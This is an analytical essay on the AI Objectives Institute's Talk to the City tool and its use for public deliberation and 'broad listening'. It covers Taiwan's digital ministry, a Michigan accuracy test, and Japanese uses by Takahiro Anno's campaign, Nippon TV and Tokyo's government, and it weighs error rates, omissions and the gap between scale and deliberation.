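*Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (2024), by the philosophers Seth Lazar and Lorenzo Manuali, argues that some parts of the democratic process have value apart from the decisions they produce, and that automating them can destroy that value. Lazar and Manuali would keep language models well away from formal democratic decisions, but see a place for them in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information and hold leaders to account. On this view, even a perfectly accurate summary could be a loss if officials read it instead of listening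 to people.

Tang preferred models of opinion clusters to models of individuals, on the grounds that people's preferences depend on the community in which they express them. But a cluster can contain its own minority. If 36 of 40 members approve a paraphrase, it has 90% support, but it may omit the one point that mattered to the other four. Turan noted that a cluster's portrait might convince outsiders even when it did not convince the cluster's members.

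Tang proposed showing people the summaries and letting them object. After the software had grouped their opinions, participants could meet and say that a quotation was out of context or that "this robot MP" did not represent them. They could also talk privately to a model of their cluster and correct it, and Tang suggested judging success by how much they corrected it. That measure is ambiguous, since many corrections could mean that people were engaged or that the model was bad. Tang also suggested asking whether a paraphrase was clear, kept the original context and specifics, and reflected the whole cluster. Turan thought that another model could score these qualities and people could check the scores.

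These checks would catch many bad paraphrases, as long as people who disagree come to the meeting and the organisers count their objections separately. But Tang said that opinion in Taiwan was not divided enough for most issues to need bridging, and suggested that a more polarised country would be a better place to test it.

### Evidence on accuracy and cost

AOI's main evidence about accuracy came from the Michigan project, which it ran with the nonprofit Silent Cry. Turan told the ministry that the data were hour-long recordings of 13 African Americans living in Detroit. *Using AI to Give People a Voice* lists digital literacy, employment and housing discrimination among the problems they shared. Members of Congress received the report, which Turan counted as a win.

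GPT-4 extracted 529 claims from the interviews. In its process card, the AI Objectives Institute (AOI) reports an initial error rate of 4.91%, or about 26 claims that were inaccurate, misfiled or removed. After corrections, AOI had removed 15 of these, or 2.84% of all claims, and kept 11. In AOI's reports so far, up to 10% of claims repeated another claim or were filed under the wrong topic.

These figures are encouraging for an early tool, but the test was weak. The interviewer judged whether the topics were sensible. Interviewers know the material well, but they are also likely to be satisfied with themes they expected. AOI does not name the person who checked the individual claims, and it reports no comparison with an independent analyst working from the same recordings.

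The error rate also doesn't count omissions. It divides the faulty claims by the claims GPT-4 extracted, so an opinion the model missed appears in neither number. If the interviews contained 600 distinct opinions, GPT-4 must have missed at least 71 of them, yet the error rate would still be 4.91%. Omissions are a particular danger for people with unusual views. If only one of 40 people complained about late rotas and GPT-4 missed it, the report would leave out the issue, but it would probably still include a complaint that 20 people shared.

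Some failures concern tone rather than fact. AOI found that GPT-4 used words such as "convict," which went against the norms of the community it was describing. This is an example of the rewording that Tang discussed. It made the summary less acceptable to the speakers, with no sign that it helped anyone else understand them.

At the time of the process card, AOI was comparing Talk to the City with older techniques for sorting text into topics. This comparison could show whether language models improve on those techniques, but not how much both miss. Hou had described a better test at the second Taiwan meeting. The workshop's facilitators would write a report, Talk to the City would generate another from the same discussion, and participants would comment on both. They could say whether a point that appeared in only one report had been left out of the other or invented.

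The cost claims are easier to accept, within limits. AOI said that processing about 100 paragraph-long responses usually cost less than $10. Tang went further in an endorsement on AOI's website, which a Japanese note, *AOIのTTTCページにAudrey Tangのコメントがある* (2024), reproduces. Tang wrote that ten years earlier g0v's volunteers could not have interviewed a representative group and combined its ideas without losing nuance, but that Talk to the City had reduced that cost "to essentially zero." This may be nearly true of the analysis, but organisers still have to find participants, hold and record the interviews, and check the output. For a public body that needs a reliable report, the checking could easily cost more than running the model.

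### The 2024 assembly on online fraud

The ministry's next assembly dealt with deepfake scams and misleading advertisements. Earlier consultations had identified these as a serious harm, so Tang wanted quick agreement on what to do rather than another open-ended search for issues. The ministry texted 200,000 random phone numbers from a trusted government number. From the people willing to take part, it selected a group that matched the population on characteristics such as gender, occupation and place of residence. Tang says 447 people participated.

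The participants met online on 23 March 2024 in groups of ten, using a Stanford platform with an automated facilitator. They could see a live transcript and correct it. To advance an idea, they had to persuade the rest of their group. Tang reported 85% agreement and said that by May the assembly's three main suggestions were in the draft Anti-Fraud Act. In April, the ministry also put the public's concerns to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

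This came closer to recursion than Recursive Public had, because one consultation supplied the subject of the next, which contributed to a bill. However, Talk to the City was not responsible for that success. In *Conversation with UK Policy Lab and TPX*, Tang said that the ministry was working with AOI to find opinion clusters and possible bridges in the transcripts, a job that used to take senior researchers about a month. But Tang called the tool experimental and said that officials had drafted the act without it, relying instead on "old-fashioned reading" of the records from the Stanford platform.

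Tang planned to use Talk to the City afterwards to help people who had not attended follow the discussion and see how the group reached its conclusions. Small citizen assemblies often struggle with this, because their members reach a consensus that their neighbours had no part in. Lazar and Manuali could also accept this use, because the software helps the public understand a decision without helping to make it.

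### Governments and firms as things to align

During the 2023 visit, Turan asked Tang how AOI's work fitted with CIP's. Tang replied that CIP assumed that safety and progress mattered and showed how public participation could improve both, for instance through better tests of AI models. Tang said AOI started from progress and participation, and focused more on using AI to improve democracy than on the reverse. Turan largely agreed, and thought safe AI would be "trivial" once societies had worked out how to serve human flourishing and align their institutions with it. Turan also said that AOI would never claim in public that AI fixes democracy.

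That optimism about safety is hard to justify, because a country with excellent institutions could still build a model whose behaviour its engineers do not understand. Turan makes a more modest argument in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), written with Andrew Konya, Aviv Ovadya and others, including Flynn Devine of Recursive Public. Like AOI, they see governments and companies as powerful systems that need aligning too. Deliberative technology already helps to align some institutions with the public will. They propose using it to align powerful AI as well, and hope that advances in AI will in turn improve the technology.

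Turan and Colleen McKenzie, also of AOI, applied the idea to Talk to the City in *How AI can be used to inform policymaking?*. They considered three uses: finding shared principles through large consultations, compiling the experiences of people in community organising, and helping decentralised organisations decide what to do. They concluded that such tools could strengthen the institutions responsible for AI governance and safety, creating a "virtuous circle." That depends on better information changing what powerful institutions do. The ministry's assemblies suggest that it can when officials have asked for the advice, but they are weaker evidence that it would change a company whose profits depend on ignoring it.

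The circle also needs a tool that can support a continuing conversation, which Talk to the City could not yet do. Tang had described a system in which participants continually improved the model by correcting its interpretation of what they said. In 2024, McKenzie acknowledged that AOI had not yet built the recursive loop that would help an ongoing discussion evolve and keep a record of it. AOI thought the best way to develop one was with a particular group or set of topics, and McKenzie called the Taiwanese government's interest perhaps the most exciting application of the tool so far.

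## Broad listening in Japan and later partnerships, 2024–2026

Some of Talk to the City's most prominent users were in Japan, and most of them did not work for AOI. They used it for what Tang and others call broad listening, the reverse of broadcasting, in which a candidate or public body uses software to take in what many people have to say. Within a year, Japanese users had tried the tool on a copyright consultation, an election campaign, television news and the Tokyo government's long-term strategy.

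### The first Japanese report

Interest in the tool spread among readers of *Plurality*, a book on technology and democracy by Tang and the economist Glen Weyl. One reader was Hirokazu Nishio, a software researcher at the Japanese company Cybozu. In *2024-06-14 Cybozu Labs Study Session Lecture Presentation*, Nishio (2024) recalled seeing Tang present the tool in Seoul in December 2023 and meeting Turan of AOI the following May.

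About two weeks after that meeting, Nishio tried the tool on public comments about AI and copyright collected by Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs. The tool extracted 5,957 opinions from 2,013 people and grouped them on a map. As Nishio (2024) explains in *TTTC*, AOI then contributed a second report on the same data, made by Zoey, an AOI staff member, with the newer "Turbo" version. Unlike the older "Scatter" version Nishio had used, Turbo let readers open a cluster and find smaller clusters inside it.

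By then Takahiro Anno, an AI engineer and novelist, had contacted Nishio after reading the Japanese translation of *Plurality*. In *Late May 2024, a turbulent time*, Nishio describes introducing Anno to Haruyuki Seki of Code for Japan, a civic technology group. Seki mentioned Talk to the City in a chat after their meeting on 23 May, and Anno thought it sounded interesting. Two weeks later, Anno announced a run for governor of Tokyo. Tang dates the decision to an online conversation with Anno.

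### Anno's campaign for governor

Anno promised to use the campaign period to listen to voters as well as address them. The team gathered public posts with the hashtag #TOKYOAI and analysed them with Talk to the City. The team's first report, on 12 June 2024, covered reactions to the announcement that Anno was running. Anno said the report gave a more concrete picture of people's interests and concerns.

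Much of what the campaign became known for came from two other systems. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Rewiring Democracy Now*, report that an AI avatar trained on Anno's manifesto answered 8,600 questions during a seventeen-day livestream. The team also put the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to shared files, and invited the public to edit it. Anno accepted 87 changes, some of them technical. One user proposed public funding for vaccinating pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus that can be dangerous to babies, and saw the change in the manifesto a day later. Japan has since adopted the same policy nationally, but Schneier and Sanders give no evidence that the manifesto contributed to this.

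All of these changes came through GitHub. Talk to the City may have influenced which subjects the team noticed, but no specific change in the manifesto can be traced to it. AOI supplied the program, and Anno's volunteers ran it and later published their version of the code.

Masatoshi Adachi, who had earlier promoted similar projects in Japan, argued that GitHub suits debates about methods better than debates about values, in a post quoted in Nishio's *Discussion of methodology vs. value equation*. This seems right, because an editor can accept or reject a proposal to fund a vaccine, but two people who disagree about how much the state should spend on health care cannot settle that by editing the same sentence.

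Anno came fifth among 56 candidates, with 154,638 votes, or 2.3%, according to Nishio's *Digest of Anno team blog in 2024 Tokyo gubernatorial election*. This was a remarkable result for an independent with no organisation behind the campaign. The result cannot show how much broad listening helped, because the avatar, the livestream and the press coverage brought Anno attention at the same time.

### Election coverage on Nippon TV

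Anno's team brought the tool to television that October, during Japan's lower house election. In *A Review of the House of Representatives Election Analysis in Broad Listening* (2024), Nishio describes how Nippon TV's *news zero* used it to sort more than 38,000 posts on X about policies, parties and candidates. Nishio adds that the broadcaster also used Talk to the City when it put live questions to sitting politicians for a special programme.

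The team improved the program for broadcast by adding a way to save favourite posts, a layout for phones and more accurate descriptions of clusters. According to an AI-written summary on Nishio's page, the team analysed a much larger number of posts on election night, 60,000 collected in 25 minutes. If that figure is right, the software had become fast, but speed was probably not the main difficulty. People who post about politics on X are an unusual group, some accounts are spam, and a false claim may be popular. The same summary mentions spam filters and manual fact-checking, both of which the broadcaster needed before it could air the results.

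### Tokyo's long-term strategy

Yuriko Koike, who won the governor's race, then brought in Anno, whom she had defeated. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *東京都 知事記者会見* (2024), a set of press conference slides, records that on 13 November he became a broad listening adviser to GovTech Tokyo, a body the metropolitan government set up in 2023 to build up its own software development. From 22 November, the government asked people what they wanted the city to be like in the 2050s. They could answer on X or by Google form, email or post.

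The government had received 11,388 ideas by 12 December, according to slides from a later press conference with the same title (2024). It extended the deadline by a week and added a second hashtag, roughly "tell Yuriko" in English. It received 27,915 opinions in total and published the analysis on 31 January 2025. Nishio (2025), in *Shin Tokyo 2050 Broad Listening*, confirms that the analysis used Talk to the City among other methods.

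The clearest result was a new set of policy fields. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *ブロードリスニングによって集まった意見について*, its own account of the exercise, shows how officials divided several fields from the previous strategy:

| Previous field | Fields in the new strategy |
|---|---|
| Children's smiles | Children; child-raising |
| Growth and learning | Education; youth |
| Culture and entertainment | Culture and entertainment; tourism |
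| Urban functions | Town planning and housing; infrastructure and transport |
| Safety and security | Urban resilience; disaster prevention; neighbourhood safety; medical care |

The youth field was entirely new. In *デジタル民主主義に関する取組紹介*, slides for a Japanese government panel, Anno named support for young people as an issue officials had overlooked. Tourism had not had its own field before, which surprised Nishio. It got one after many people wrote about the city's appeal to visitors and the strain visitors cause.

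Nishio's lecture suggests why the software helped here. The Japanese anthropologist Jiro Kawakita criticised people who sort notes into boxes chosen in advance, and proposed building groups from the notes themselves. Clustering software does something similar. It may show a city that residents group their problems differently from the way its departments divide up their work. "Safety," for instance, can mean earthquakes to one person and burglary to another.

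It is less clear how much this changed policy. The Tokyo government also based the reorganisation of the fields on what officials thought needed strengthening. Its document lists summaries of opinions beside "related" strategies but does not show which measures depended on those opinions. For example, a call to bury power lines appears beside a programme to remove utility poles. The reorganisation is good evidence that the analysis affected how the government arranged its plans, but weak evidence that it affected the government's decisions about what to do.

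In his slides, Anno, who advised the project, credits the new process with bringing in 100 times as many comments as before and with finishing in a day work that had taken weeks by hand. Much of the increase in comments probably came from the governor's publicity and from collecting posts from X. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's account of a United Nations event, *Tokyo Showcases Its Approach to OSS at UN Open Source Week 2026*, describes the input as feedback from about 27,000 residents, but the government's earlier document counted opinions, not people, and included contributors who lived outside Tokyo.

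### Is Kouchou AI a fork?

In January 2025, Anno launched Digital Democracy 2030, a politically neutral project to build open-source tools for democracy. Two months later, the project released Kouchou AI, whose name combines the Japanese words for "broad" and "listen." In posts collected in *public information AI* (2025), Nishio writes that the program "partially utilizes" Talk to the City, while Anno says the team made it "with reference to" the older tool.

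Kouchou AI is therefore a fork only in a loose sense. Its developers reused part of AOI's work, but they started a separate project and added a good deal of their own. GovTech Tokyo's version of AOI's code, which it keeps on GitHub under the original name, is a fork in a stricter sense.

The main change with Kouchou AI was that people could use it without an engineer. Earlier, an analyst had to run scripts by hand. Nishio (2025), in *Digital Democracy 2030 Study Group*, explains that users could upload a spreadsheet and get a report themselves. Tang had asked AOI for something close to this in 2023. By 11 April, more than 500 people, including programmers, designers and local officials, had joined the project's online workspace.

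Kouchou AI and AOI's current version of Talk to the City also group opinions differently. In AOI's version, which the institute describes as a way of analysing "detailed, qualitative data," a language model proposes topics and sorts claims into a nested tree. Kouchou AI keeps the embedding-based clustering of the earlier Talk to the City and adds levels that readers can open one by one, as well as a function that picks out the densest clusters, where many people have made nearly the same point.

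Suppose a city asks for comments on its buses. Two hundred people send almost the same sentence objecting to a fare rise, and three people describe, in different words, how hard it is to board with a wheelchair. The density function will highlight the fare complaints, which helps an official who wants to know what many people are saying. But it will do so whether the two hundred wrote independently or copied a campaign's template. Anno's team knew about this risk and listed a defence against "majority attack" among its planned features. A topic tree can give wheelchair access its own branch even if only three people mention it, provided the model detects what their comments have in common.

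### What AOI gave up by sharing the code

Talk to the City uses the AGPL, a licence that lets anyone copy and change a program. People who offer a changed version to others, including over the internet, must share its code on the same terms. This lets AOI use improvements made in Japan, but not decide what Japanese developers build, whose opinions they analyse or how carefully they check the results.

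AOI had expected to play a larger part. On a 2023 visit to Taiwan's digital ministry, Turan said that people wanted to work on features the ministry would use, and was looking for strategic directions to give them, according to the ministry's record. By 2025, Anno's team was setting its own directions, based on the needs of Japanese politicians and local governments. Tokyo presented Talk to the City at the United Nations in 2026 and named the tool, but not AOI, in its published account of the event.

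This is mostly a success for a nonprofit that wants better public deliberation, since a small lab in another country could hardly have provided the Japanese volunteers, the television deal or the access to Tokyo's government. But AOI measured the program's error rates in Michigan, using English-language interviews and one version of the program. Those rates are very weak evidence of how accurate a Japanese fork is when it applies different instructions and clustering to short posts from X.

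### AOI's partners in 2025 and 2026

During this period, AOI itself worked with the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures modernise, on Departure Dialogues, which collects the reflections of people leaving the US Congress. The project suits the newer version of the tool well because departing staff can explain at length why an office works badly. AOI also had contacts about peacebuilding with CMI, the Finnish mediation organisation founded by Martti Ahtisaari. These contacts did not amount to a pilot and do not yet provide evidence on whether the tool can help in a conflict.

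In June 2025, AOI and Shu-Yang Lin of vTaiwan set out a framework for augmented deliberation, a term from Tang and Weyl's circle for using AI to support a discussion among people. In this work, AOI returned to supporting continuing conversations, which its tool had not yet been able to do in Taiwan. AOI was still publishing a newsletter in February 2026.

### Where the allies stand

CIP has moved from individual assemblies towards Global Dialogues, a repeated consultation with people in many countries about AI. vTaiwan continues as a volunteer community without direct government support. Since leaving the ministry, Tang has promoted broad listening abroad as Taiwan's cyber ambassador. In a talk transcribed on SayIt, Tang said that Japan's ruling party and its two largest opposition parties had all taken up the approach. Nishio's notes from April 2025 give a more modest account, with encouraging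 remarks from opposition politicians and Nishio's hope that the ruling party would join in.

Polis is still available as open-source software. Google's Jigsaw unit has released tools that use language models to summarise Polis-style conversations, so a public body no longer needs AOI to produce those summaries. Tang informally used the name "Polis 2.0" for a different combination, in which Talk to the City would find clusters in Polis data and participants would chat with a virtual leader of each cluster. Nishio found such chats "not very exciting," probably because people are not used to talking to a cluster with no character of its own.

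Anno has gone furthest in politics, winning a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament in July 2025. Anno's new party, Team Mirai, received more than 1.5 million votes. Its manifesto drew about 9,700 suggestions, most of them through Idobata, a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed edit. The party accepted 348. The chatbot made contributing much easier, but by Schneier and Sanders's figures, the party accepted about 2% of the suggestions made through it, compared with most of the roughly 200 that came by other routes. People wrote those edits themselves, and some of them may have been party volunteers making corrections.

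### Scale, deliberation and government response

Supporters of these projects argue that listening at scale strengthens democracy because it lets politicians hear from people they would otherwise miss. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, objects that scale is not the same as deliberation. In Tokyo's exercise, for example, some contributors wanted the city to attract more tourists, while others complained that foreign visitors were crowding residents out. The software put both views under tourism, but neither group had to answer the other. Nobody learned whether the first group would accept higher prices for visitors or whether the second would accept more visitors if the trains were less crowded.

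In *Putting a place where good discussions can take place after visualization*, Nishio similarly criticized Anno's campaign because people who saw the map of opinions had nowhere to meet and discuss it. Nishio proposed a cycle in which people see the results, reconsider and write better comments. This would bring some of the benefits of discussion, although reading a summary of an opponent's view demands less than replying to the opponent.

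To get more depth from each person, Team Mirai uses an AI interviewer that asks people to explain their answers and then tests those answers against specific cases. By December 2025, it had conducted more than 8,200 interviews. One person spent forty minutes on a bill to shrink parliament, and rejected the chatbot's questions about electoral systems to make the simpler point that politicians should show they can reform themselves. A survey with fixed answers would probably have missed this. But each person is still talking only with a machine. Anno uses the results to find views the party had not considered, rather than treating them as votes. That is a sound answer to DemocracyNext as long as the decision that follows involves some real deliberation, among citizens or in parliament.

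Anno's slides compare Taiwan's platform for reaching many people with its platform for deeper debate. Join, the government's petition site, has 1.5 million registered users in a country of about 23 million. It is easy to understand but has no way to deepen a debate. vTaiwan brings officials, experts and affected groups together and is better at building agreement, but it is complicated and harder to join. A government could use broad listening to find the issues and a smaller assembly to work through them, much as Taiwan did with online fraud.

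The other common objection is that governments often collect views without acting on them. After Tokyo published its draft strategy, it held a conventional consultation and received 261 submissions containing 582 points. Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *意見募集結果* prints a summary of each with a reply. When someone asked for a metropolitan children's centre in the Tama area of western Tokyo, the government answered only that it would use the opinion for future reference. Several other replies describe existing policies and end with the same phrase. These answers do not tell people whether anyone considered their idea or why it failed. The much larger exercise before the consultation placed contributors on a map but gave them no individual replies.

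Anno agrees that this objection has weight, and argues that people will tire of taking part unless visible political action follows. The GitHub manifesto met that standard on a small scale, because contributors could see whether Anno had accepted their edits. Join meets it nationally. If a petition gains 5,000 supporters within 60 days, the responsible department must reply in writing within two months. By January 2025, 346 petitions had passed the threshold and the government had adopted 172 of them as policy.

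This is a strong reply, but it credits a rule about government that any public body could adopt without an AI tool. The rule may also not be enough by itself. After visiting Taiwan, Anno reported that use of Join had shrunk and that the platform had lost its engineering support and its best-known champion when Tang left office.
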